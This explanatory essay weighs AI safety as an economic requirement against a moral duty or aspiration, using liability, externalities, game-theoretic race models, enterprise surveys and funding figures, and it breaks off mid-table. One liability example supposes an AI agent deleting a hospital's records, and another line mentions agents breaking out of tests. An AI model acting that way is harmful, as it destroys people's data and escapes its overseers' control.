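# Whether AI safety should be treated as an economic requirement or a moral aspiration

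## What economic requirement, moral duty and moral aspiration mean

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because their developers lose control of them. Much of this work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, and it takes money and time. People who want more of it disagree about how to get it. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a committee of Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to hold the makers of AI liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The same month, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company had tried to put prudence before profit. He called it "incumbent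 on every frontier AI company" to act as if a rival's recent accident had been its own.

One way to frame the disagreement is to ask whether safety is an economic requirement or a moral aspiration. Neither man fits entirely on one side, since Amodei also blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and wants governments to intervene. Part of the problem is that this framing conflates what kind of reason a company has for safety with how binding that reason is.

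### Kinds of reason and how far they bind

A company has an economic reason for a safety measure if the measure saves or earns the company money. It has a moral reason if the measure protects people the company ought not to endanger, or serves some wider good. Either kind of reason can make the measure required or leave it optional, which gives four combinations.

| | Binding | Optional |
|---|---|---|
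| Economic reason | Economic requirement: a developer tests its model for security holes because its bank customers would otherwise leave, and losing them would cost more than the tests. | Commercial opportunity: a developer publishes unusually full safety reports in the hope of attracting customers, though it would do well enough without them. |
| Moral reason | Moral duty: a developer warns users that a flaw in its model exposes their medical records, because silence would wrong them whatever the warning costs. | Moral aspiration: a developer gives its best safety tools to smaller companies free of charge, when nobody could blame it for keeping them. |

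"Economic requirement or moral aspiration?" offers a choice between two opposite corners of this table and leaves out moral duty. "Binding" also means something different in each row. An economic requirement binds a company only if it wants to make money, and only while prices stay as they are. If the banks stop caring about security, the requirement disappears. A moral duty is owed to other people, so a company that fails in it wrongs them, however expensive compliance is.

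A measure can move from one category to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. On this account, a practice that began as an optional advantage for one company becomes an economic requirement for its rivals once losing recruits costs them more than copying it would. This does not require anyone to change their moral views, though the account is Amodei's description of his own company.

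### Fuller's two moralities

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964), in *The Morality of Law*, distinguished a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. This distinction shows why it is a mistake to treat whatever the law or the market does not demand as optional, as the word "moral" often suggests in everyday talk.

The morality of duty consists of the basic rules without which people could not live together, such as the rule against killing, and anyone who breaks them does wrong. The morality of aspiration concerns excellence and the fullest use of human powers. Fuller found it most plainly in Greek philosophy, where a man who did less than he could was faulted for falling short, not for doing wrong. Following Adam Smith, he compared duties to the rules of grammar and aspirations to critics' advice on how to write beautifully. Both are kinds of morality, and duties such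 as the rule against killing are not optional.

Fuller applied the distinction to gambling for high stakes. Someone judging it by the morality of duty asks whether it does so much harm that everyone should refrain from it. A lawmaker could use almost the same reasoning, adding practical questions such as how to tell a harmless bet from a ruinous one. Someone judging it by the morality of aspiration asks whether gambling is worthy of a human being, and can respond with disdain at most. Lawmakers cannot base a statute on that disdain, because the law has no way to compel people to be excellent.

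The example has a parallel in the AI dispute. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused technology companies of "gambling with our lives". Unlike a card player who stakes his own money, the companies in Coxon's account are risking other people's lives. He may be wrong about the size of the danger, but he is accusing the companies of wrongdoing, and a company does not answer that accusation by saying that safety is an ideal it works hard towards.

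People disagree about where duty stops. Fuller imagined a scale running from the most basic demands of social life up to the highest human ambitions, with a pointer marking where duty ends and the challenge of excellence begins. Some people keep pushing the pointer up and others keep pulling it down, and he considered placing it one of the hardest tasks of social philosophy. But he rejected the idea that people must agree on what perfection looks like before they can place it. If a workmate asks for a hammer, you know not to hand him a rope, even if you don't know what he is building. Similarly, the fact that nobody can yet describe a perfectly safe AI system does not mean that nobody can tell when a release is reckless.

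In *The Morality of Aspiration*, the legal theorist Wibren van der Burg argues that as one moves from duty towards aspiration, the obligation weakens, its content becomes vaguer, and more depends on personal judgement. His main example is medicine. Obtaining a patient's consent before treatment is a duty that a rule can state. Being a good doctor takes more than that, but what more it takes varies with the doctor and the patient, and if lawmakers try to write it all down, doctors practise defensively for fear of lawsuits. The opposite error, pursuing an aspiration without a firm sense of minimum duties, is worse for the patient. A doctor devoted to curing cancer might then sacrifice the people in her care to find the cure. The same danger could arise when a company justifies its speed by the diseases that AI may one day cure.

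Van der Burg also cites a warning by the trade law scholar J. H. Jackson that states may start to treat strict treaty obligations as mere aspirations if a treaty contains both. A similar risk arises when a company's safety policy puts "we will not release a model that fails this test" beside "we strive to lead the industry in safety".

Such policies are examples of voluntary commitments, public promises by a company that no law obliges it to keep. "Voluntary" means only that breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. The company was free not to promise, but promises are a familiar source of duty, and people who relied on a definite one have a complaint if the company drops it. Lawmakers can add a legal penalty, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed to do with a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Anyone who tried to get round the ban would face up to 20 years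 in prison, according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). If building such a system would wrong the people it endangers, it would do so even before the law passed. The prison term would add a self-interested reason for people whom the moral one had not moved.

### How danger comes to have a price

AI safety work includes research on how to train models that behave as intended and how to see what is going on inside them. Developers also test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards against misuse. They secure their systems against thieves and against AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) that might break out of a test. Sometimes they hold a model back, either by choice or because a government makes them.

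Safety research and testing require salaries and computing power, but some of the results improve the product, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask. A delay brings in no revenue while it lasts and may let a competitor take the lead. Companies therefore have much stronger economic reasons for research and testing than for delay.

The economic reasons for AI safety are weaker than they should be because of externalities, which are costs of an activity that fall on people other than those who carry it out. A commentary in The National on AI companies' calls for regulation uses the economist Arthur Pigou's example of a factory whose smoke damages the neighbours' health, a cost that does not appear in the factory's accounts. A fraud or a cyberattack carried out with an AI model can likewise cost the developer little and the victim a great deal. According to the commentary, one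 difference is that people could see, trace and measure the smoke, whereas a developer cannot always predict what its model will be able to do.

Suppose a safety measure costs C and reduces expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do) by H. The measure is worth its cost to society if C is less than H. But the company would bear only a share s of the harm, so the measure pays for the company only if C is less than s × H. When s is one twentieth, the company has no economic reason to spend more than five cents to prevent a dollar of harm. Internalising an externality means making whoever causes a cost bear it, which here amounts to raising s towards 1.

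Some safety work is also a public good, meaning that many people can benefit from it at once without using it up, and it is hard to exclude anyone. Examples include a published method for making models safer and a lower risk of worldwide disaster. A company that pays for either gets a small part of the benefit, while its rivals benefit for free. Restraint works the same way, and The National uses this to explain why companies would ask for regulation of their own industry. Under common rules, no company has to bear the cost of restraint alone.

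Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm one has caused, is the most direct way for a court to raise s. Its two main forms are negligence, which makes a company pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and strict liability, which makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. If a developer's AI agent deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show in a negligence case that the developer left out a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the loss.

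A finding of negligence means that the company fell below a standard it owed to others, which is close to the language of duty. Strict liability, by contrast, can apply to a company that did nothing wrong. According to Fuller, the law generally does not hold people liable for purely accidental injuries, but it makes an exception when they start an enterprise whose risks they can foresee and count in advance as an "actuarial cost" of the business.

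Both forms work less well for catastrophic risk, the chance of a harm so large that no company or insurer could compensate for it. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe, and damages beyond what it can pay give it no reason to take more care. So for the worst accidents, s stays well below 1 even under the strictest possible law.

### Three claims about cost

Someone who says that safety is "really" a matter of economics may be making a descriptive claim, a strategic claim or a normative claim.

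The descriptive claim is that companies fund safety only when danger would cost them money. Karpf (2026) comes close to this claim in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money" and that regulation works by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Because of the word "only", a single safety measure that a company knowingly funded at a lasting loss would refute the claim. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Such a decision would be a counterexample if it brought no later gain in recruits, customers or reputation, but his own story about recruits makes this hard to establish.

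The strategic claim is that people who want more safety will get more of it by arguing from cost than from right and wrong. This is a claim about persuasion, and it may be true for some audiences and not others. A company's finance director and a parliamentary committee, for example, may respond to different arguments.

The normative claim, about what ought to count, has two versions. In the cruder one, cost is the right reason for safety, so a company should protect people only as far as harming them would cost it money. The more defensible version uses cost to measure how much safety is enough. Society should keep spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm, counting harm to everyone. That calculation needs a money figure for risks to life, and economists use the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate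 a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. A person can hold this second version for moral reasons, since it gives a stranger's loss the same weight as the company's.

Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false. The descriptive claim alone would be true if companies paid for safety only when danger cost them money, but legislators imposed those costs because voters thought it wrong to endanger strangers, and the voters were right whatever safety cost. Moral argument would then have done the persuading, and cost would be neither the right reason for safety nor the right measure of it. The strategic claim alone would be true if many executives funded safety out of conviction and had a real duty to do so, but were already doing all they could, and only money would move the others. The normative claim alone would be true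 if weighing costs against harms were the right way to decide how much safety to buy, but companies acted from conviction and talk of money discouraged them. One way this might happen is what economists call crowding out, where attaching a payment or a fine to some conduct weakens the moral or social motive for it.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. Records of what companies spent, and when, are relevant to the descriptive claim. Testing the strategic claim requires comparing campaigns that used different arguments. Even complete spending records cannot settle what a company owes to the people it puts at risk.

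### A delayed release

In an invented example, a developer has a finished and profitable model. Three more months of testing and repairs would cost it $300 million in lost profit. Releasing the model now carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $400 million. The delay would remove that risk.

If the courts would make the developer pay in full, and it had the money to do so, waiting would save it $100 million on average. A developer that waits for that reason is meeting an economic requirement. If a statute capped its damages at $5 billion, the expected bill would drop to $100 million and releasing the model immediately would become more profitable than waiting, though the outsiders would face the same danger. Other costs, such as lost customers or more expensive insurance, could make waiting more profitable again.

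Whether the delay is a duty depends on how grave the harm would be, whether the developer can foresee it, whether the people at risk have accepted that risk, and whether a cheaper precaution would protect them equally well. The cap changes none of these, so if release would wrong those people, the developer must wait even with the cap in place. The developer may object that a competitor is about to release a similar model anyway. This objection is weaker as an appeal to reciprocity than as a point about results. Fuller did tie duty to reciprocity, and allowed that a person may feel released from a duty towards someone who plainly does not intend to return it. But here the competitor is the one refusing to reciprocate, while the people at risk are bystanders. The point about results has more force because, if the competitor's model would cause the same accident, the delay may protect nobody.

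The delay would be a moral aspiration if the tests were complete and everyone concerned could reasonably accept the remaining risk, but the developer waited another month to turn its testing methods into a free tool for smaller companies. It would deserve praise for that, but nobody would have had grounds to complain if it had released the model on time.

An outsider who sees only that a company has delayed a model's release cannot tell which of these reasons was behind the delay, and there may be more than one. A change in the costs reveals more, since a company that was waiting only because of its expected bill will release the model once the cap takes effect.

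## The argument that companies pay for safety only when danger costs them money

Robert Armstrong (2026) argues in *AI companies are just companies*, a Financial Times column of 30 April, that AI companies will put maximising shareholder returns, within the limits of the law, before everything else. When that goal conflicts with a company's own principles, "profit will win every time". Armstrong is sure that Dario Amodei means what he says about steering AI away from bad outcomes, but equally sure that his sincerity makes no difference. He thinks the pursuit of profit usually serves the common good, but that companies pay for the externalities they create only when somebody forces them to.

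Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Managers answer to investors, who can replace them.
2. Much of the harm from unsafe AI falls on outsiders, people who neither own the company nor buy from it.
3. Making AI safer takes money and time.
4. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals loses ground to them, until it falls into line or drops out.
5. So companies will spend too little on safety until somebody makes them pay for danger.

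The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, supports much of this. In its discussion of market failures, it says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without her consent, the harm falls on her rather than on the company that built the system. The report also says that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

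Their conclusion is weaker than Armstrong's, though. They write that market forces may leave companies doing less about risk than would be best for society, but companies could still be doing quite a lot. The premises support only this weaker conclusion. A company could spend heavily on safety because its customers want it or its founders believe in it, and still spend too little to protect outsiders.

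### Two developers and a charge

An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Two developers are building similar models, and each can be careful or careless. The table gives one developer's profit in millions of dollars.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 45 | 25 |
| It is careless | 70 | 50 |

Each careless developer also causes outsiders an expected harm of 40. The table omits this because neither developer pays for it.

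Each developer earns 25 more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless. Together they make 100, while outsiders lose 80. If both were careful, they would make 90 together and outsiders would lose nothing.

Suppose a court or a government charges each careless developer an amount t. Carelessness then earns 70 − t against a careful rival and 50 − t against a careless one, while care still earns 45 and 25. Care becomes more profitable, whatever the rival does, once t exceeds 25. The charge can be less than the full harm of 40, but a charge of 20 would leave both developers careless. The share of the harm that a developer bears has to exceed 25/40, or 0.625.

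A developer that cares about outsiders may be careful even without a charge. Suppose one developer counts each dollar that outsiders lose as a loss of w dollars of its own. It then counts the harm from carelessness as a loss of 40w, so it will be careful if w is greater than 0.625, just as it would be if it were charged more than 25 for carelessness. But its rival still earns 25 more by being careless, so the careful developer makes 25 and the rival makes 70. Outsiders lose 40 instead of 80, but the careless developer now has nearly three times as much money to put into its next model.

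Most consciences are probably weaker than that, but a developer with a weaker one may still want regulation. In the example, a developer would prefer both companies to be careful if 45 is more than 50 − 80w, or w is greater than 0.0625. So a developer with w between 0.0625 and 0.625 would be careless without a rule but would welcome one that bound both companies, because being careful alone costs 25 and being careful together costs 5. Executives who ask for regulation of their own industry may be in this position.

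Conscience and charges can also work together. If w is 0.25, the developer already acts as if it faced a charge of 10, so a fine of just over 15 would make it careful. This assumes the fine does not weaken the developer's conscience.

### What investors demand

Armstrong's evidence for the power of investors is the amount of money involved. The largest technology companies planned to invest more than $600 billion in AI in a single year, and OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in one funding round. Investors want a high return, and the companies know they will soon need more money. A Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its internal targets for sales and users moved the Nasdaq index. Armstrong concludes that investors will sack a chief executive who balances safety and competition in a way they dislike.

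The Nasdaq episode shows that investors watch revenue closely, but not that they would sack somebody for caution, and Armstrong names no executive who lost a job that way. Investors also have reason to fear an accident that would ruin the company. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that this fear is weakest where it is most needed. The managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure both to keep the company alive and to win the race, and the paper argues that both pressures lead them to take too little care over unlikely but very large accidents. A company that could run out of money in two years gains little by preventing a disaster that might happen in ten years.

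In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, reject the premise that companies care only about profit, although they use it in most of their analysis. They write that companies consist of people who care what their products do to others, and that such motives nearly always favour safety. Assuming that profit is the only motive therefore gives a worst case. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

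### Who gets hurt

Askell and colleagues expect that many of the people harmed by AI will have had no say in buying it. When a court uses a biased program to predict who will reoffend, the program's errors harm the defendants. Future generations may also suffer from decisions made now, and they cannot sue or buy from a competitor.

Some harm to outsiders also hurts the industry. According to one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because the public and regulators would turn against them. But in another comment, an anonymous participant expected market forces to push companies into releasing models even when they knew that severe harm was probable.

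Fear of a backlash after an accident gives developers an economic reason for safety, but that reason is weakened because the backlash would also hit careful developers. Each developer therefore bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness. One remedy the study records is for developers to set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. They would then pay for one another's accidents and have a reason to police one another.

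### What care costs

Besides requiring research, testing and delay, safety can make a product worse at its job, as Askell and colleagues point out. For example, a manufacturer might limit the speed of a self-driving car. Sometimes safety means giving up a product altogether, such as a facial recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. Delay costs a company most when being first is valuable. The first company to market may win customers who find it inconvenient to switch later, and it can buy up scarce hardware and hire scarce talent before its competitors do.

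Being first is not always valuable, however. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and see what regulators decide. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the advantages of going first, and they say their own analysis covers pessimistic scenarios in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage. In the two-developer example, the careful company loses 25 largely because its rival gets ahead. If customers were happy to wait a few months for a better-tested model, the loss might be 5, and a much smaller charge or a much weaker conscience would be enough to keep the company careful.

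### What customers will pay for

Customers can make danger costly for companies without help from the law, if they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how far this goes, using a mathematical model of an AI supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with their customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider pays nothing.

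The companies act in sequence. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using it. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to buy for its own version. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly training prevents them. N is the effective amount of safety training, which combines the agency's own training, k, with the provider's, n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general training only partly carries over to the agency's particular work.

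An agency that reduces its accident costs saves money on its existing sales and takes sales from its competitors. The industry as a whole benefits only from the saving, because the extra sales come from other agencies. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. According to Tsoy's formulas, if there are m agencies whose products have a similarity of γ (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), an agency's profit is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's profit is. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, that is about 2.3 times. If β is 1, each agency ends up with roughly one and a half times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

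Tsoy's model is a serious challenge to the premise that competition reduces safety, because in it a cartel of agencies would spend less on safety than competing agencies do. But Tsoy also finds that stiffer competition can reduce total spending on safety, because it shrinks each agency's profits and therefore its capacity to invest.

A frontier developer is in the provider's position, where the incentives are weaker. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it earns a return only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the agencies. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and gets half the gain from each negotiation, and ρ is 0.5. If the agencies also do some training, then under the formulas the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit. The agencies would be willing to pay for more if they could act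 together, but each negotiates alone.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that more training can be expected to reduce. Tsoy also compares safety spending with the level that would be most profitable for the industry. The model's main measure of welfare does not directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers, let alone to outsiders. An agency could therefore spend more on safety than the industry would like and still spend too little to protect the people its chatbot misleads.

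Recent surveys suggest that business customers do care about some kinds of safety. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports the answers of 500 managers at American companies with at least 5,000 employees. In July, 78% called accuracy very important in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms, 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, and 73% of legal and compliance requirements. Total cost came eighth out of 12 factors, at 52%. Among companies this size that had changed AI tools in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and only 22% gave lower cost.

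These are mostly dangers to the customer. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its files or give its staff wrong figures. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. Legal compliance is a partial exception, because a bank that is liable for harm to outsiders will want a model that does not cause it. In that case, the law creates the incentive and customers pass it on to the developer.

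Managers' purchases may also differ from their survey answers. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* claims that businesses choose Anthropic's model, Claude, for its predictability. It cites figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%.

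Anthropic's growth is less disputed than its market share, but safety may not explain that growth. According to SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?*, the research firm ETR found that the proportion of businesses using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in a year. ETR attributed much of the rise to coding assistants. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* reported in 2025 that developers consistently chose the newest models even as older ones became cheaper, which suggests they were paying for performance.

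An earlier Menlo Ventures survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, comes closest to a direct comparison. Of the organisations asked about their reasons for switching models, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. But the survey combined security and safety in one answer, so a company worried about its trade secrets would have given the same reply as one worried about harm to strangers. None of these figures shows that customers will pay to protect people other than themselves.

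### Races, and ways out of them

A developer has little reason to slow down when customers cannot judge its model's safety, and competition pushes it to move faster. Askell and colleagues describe how this can become a race to the bottom. One developer cuts its testing to move faster, which improves its chances of winning at the others' expense, so they cut their testing to catch up. They all end up in much the same competitive positions as before, but their products are more dangerous.

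Drug companies also gain from being quick to market, yet they have not kept cutting safety to beat each other. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have already made failures expensive in older industries. This supports the conclusion of Armstrong's argument, since making failures expensive seems to work. Askell and colleagues expect all three pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers and regulators cannot easily tell how dangerous a model is, developers can move to another country, and the worst accidents would cost more than any company could pay. If one developer suddenly got far ahead of the rest, market forces and liability might barely restrain it.

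Companies might also agree to be careful. For Askell and colleagues, whether a developer should cooperate in this way depends partly on p, the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. Care is the better choice if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is what the developer earns if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. With the profits in the two-developer example, the left side comes to 25 + 20p and the right side to 50 + 20p. Carelessness wins by 25 at every value of p, so trusting the rival makes no difference.

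Trust starts to matter if customers or staff leave a developer that is visibly more careless than its rival. Suppose such a developer earns 40 instead of 70, while its careful rival earns 35 instead of 25. Care is then the better choice whenever p is greater than three quarters. The warning about self-fulfilling assumptions applies here, because if each developer believes that the other cares only about profit, p will be low, both will be careless, and each will take the other's carelessness as proof that its belief was correct.

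Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation. But retaliation deters cheating only if it leaves the cheater worse off. In the original example, a developer that retaliates by becoming careless leaves both companies earning 50 instead of 45, so the threat deters nobody. Developers must first have some reason to avoid carelessness, whether charges, lost customers or conscience.

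It matters what exactly becomes expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance gives it a better chance of winning, and more safety makes it less likely to cause a disaster. A disaster would hurt every developer, so all of them have some reason to avoid one. Performance p and safety s depend on the computing power spent on each, X_p and X_s:

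p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as spending rises. The important quantity, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. θ can be low or even negative when only safe products perform well in the market, as may be true of self-driving cars.

Cheaper computing power lets developers afford more of both performance and safety, but Jensen and colleagues find that whether this makes AI safer depends on θ. If identical developers double their spending on both, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, s rises by about 19% if θ is 0.5, but falls by about 29% if θ is 2. Making computing power more expensive therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on computing power also raises the cost of all AI development,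 while a charge for harm raises the cost only of dangerous development.

Jensen and colleagues also question whether strengthening a conscientious company makes a race safer. If one developer fears disaster more than its rival, giving the more cautious one cheaper computing power can reduce safety overall, because the rival neglects safety to keep up. Only a very large subsidy reliably helps, by putting one developer so far ahead that it no longer needs to race. They solved the model by computer for many different values, so the results are not proofs, and the model assumes that the prize for winning does not grow with performance. Unlike in the two-developer example, where the rival was careless anyway, one company's strength can make another more careless in this model.

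### A duty not to profit from market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that companies have moral duties that follow from the purpose of markets, whereas the argument so far has treated conscience as something a company may or may not have. He thinks markets deserve our support because, under the right conditions, they lead to efficient outcomes, in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Those conditions fail when a company can push costs onto outsiders or hide a product's defects. Heath concludes that managers have a duty not to make money from such failures, because doing so doesn't serve the purpose that justifies markets.

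Armstrong defends the profit rule because profit and the common good usually coincide. Heath can accept this and reply that a company's permission to pursue profit ends where they diverge. According to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, companies should therefore minimise negative externalities, reduce imbalances of information, and not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (Cohen and Peterson, 2019) describes Heath's approach as regulation plus "beyond-compliance norms". Under this approach, a developer would have to take some precautions that the law does not require.

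The economist Kenneth Arrow similarly interpreted moral codes as "reactions of society to compensate for market failures", in a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Kenneth Arrow*. He gave the example of trust. If people could not rely on each other's word, they would need expensive guarantees for every deal, and many worthwhile deals would never happen. On this view, morality has a practical use where law and prices do not apply. Arrow did not see it as a replacement for law, and according to Cato's *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*, he thought that public policies and social norms influence each other as they develop.

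William Baumol, another economist, gave the standard reply to appeals of this kind. In a fully competitive market, a company that spends money on virtue has higher costs than its rivals. Unless its customers will pay the difference, they go elsewhere, and the company shrinks or closes. Less scrupulous companies take over its business, and outsiders are no safer. Anyone who wants companies to behave better should therefore change the rules for all of them.

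Baumol's reply is strongest where profits are thin and customers can switch easily. The conscientious developer in the example still earns 25, so it gives up a lot of money but stays in business. Frontier AI developers have few competitors, which might leave them some room to act on conscience, but they also need enormous amounts of new capital, and a company that earns less than its rivals may struggle to raise it. The amount of room will vary by company.

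*What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that Heath's theory has a related difficulty: once markets fall short of the ideal, it requires either too much or too little. In the example, a duty to be careful whatever the rival does would make the developer give up half of the 50 it would otherwise earn, but a duty that let the developer copy its rival would protect nobody.

Neither objection has much force against Heath's duty not to oppose regulation that corrects a market failure. Suppose a legislature proposes to charge each careless developer 30. Both developers would then be careful and earn 45 each, 5 less than they earn now, and neither would lose ground to the other. Outsiders would avoid a loss of 80. A developer can cite competition as its reason for not being careful alone, but competition does not force it to lobby against the charge.

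## How much is spent on AI safety and how much would be worth spending

Donors funded AI safety research years before any law dealt specifically with frontier AI. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on dangers from powerful technologies, and that summer the institute granted about $7 million to 37 research teams. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, soon became a larger donor. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to a new research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

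Companies were hiring safety researchers by around 2016, when staff at Google and OpenAI joined academics in writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of technical problems for the field. Governments began funding safety work later. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

By 2025 individual programmes were larger, though still small compared with the industry. That year Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million in technical safety grants, and the British institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Each figure is the budget for a single programme, not the organisation's total spending on safety.

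Musk and Moskovitz gave money for AI safety when nobody was going to charge them for unsafe AI, so it is false that people pay for safety only when danger would cost them money. Armstrong's claim concerns only companies, and the evidence about them is less clear. OpenAI had no shareholders when it set up its first safety team. Google did, but a company may hire safety researchers because it expects their work to improve its products or attract other scientists. Companies paid for some safety work before anyone made danger expensive for them, but we can't tell from the early history that they expected to lose money on it.

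### What the totals count

No frontier developer publishes an audited figure for its spending on safety. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to one safety effort, but that promise does not establish how much it spent. Auditors would also struggle to decide what to count. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could record the cost as either safety or product development.

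The pseudonymous forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) estimates that global spending on AI safety was just over $100 million in 2024. The post, which was written with help from AI, gives no source for this figure and does not specify whether it includes company teams, so the figure is at best a rough guide to scale.

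In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year, which is about 3,000 times the estimate for safety spending. Even if actual safety spending were ten times that estimate, it would be about a third of a cent for every dollar of AI investment. Data centres cost far more than researchers, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

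Even a small share of AI spending may be enough for safety. Nobody thinks a car maker should spend as much on brakes as on the rest of the car. Deciding how much to spend on AI safety requires some way of comparing money with a reduced chance of disaster.

### A price on a small chance of death

Governments already compare the cost of safety measures with the value of the lives they save. According to Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which prevent about 5,000 deaths. That is about $1.2 million per death prevented. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so by that standard airbags are well worth their cost.

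In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same value to the danger that AI might kill everyone.

1. Avoiding one expected death is worth about $10 million.
2. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 1% risk of death from it.
3. Removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person.
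4. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so this is more than a year's output.
5. If the danger lies 20 years ahead, people can spread the payment over 20 years. That comes to $5,000 a year each, or between 5% and 6% of GDP.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues that people have recently accepted large losses to avoid a smaller risk than many experts attribute to AI, though he does not claim that they gave up the right amount.

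The $100,000 is a ceiling, since it is what people should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody is offering to do that. The answer therefore depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Jones's draft of March 2025 handles this with an assumption that can be written as

R = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G].

R is the risk that remains after the country has spent G years' worth of GDP on safety. δ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending can remove. ξ is the fraction of this removable part that one year's GDP would remove. In the main case, δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending one year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

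For this case, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how this amount changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
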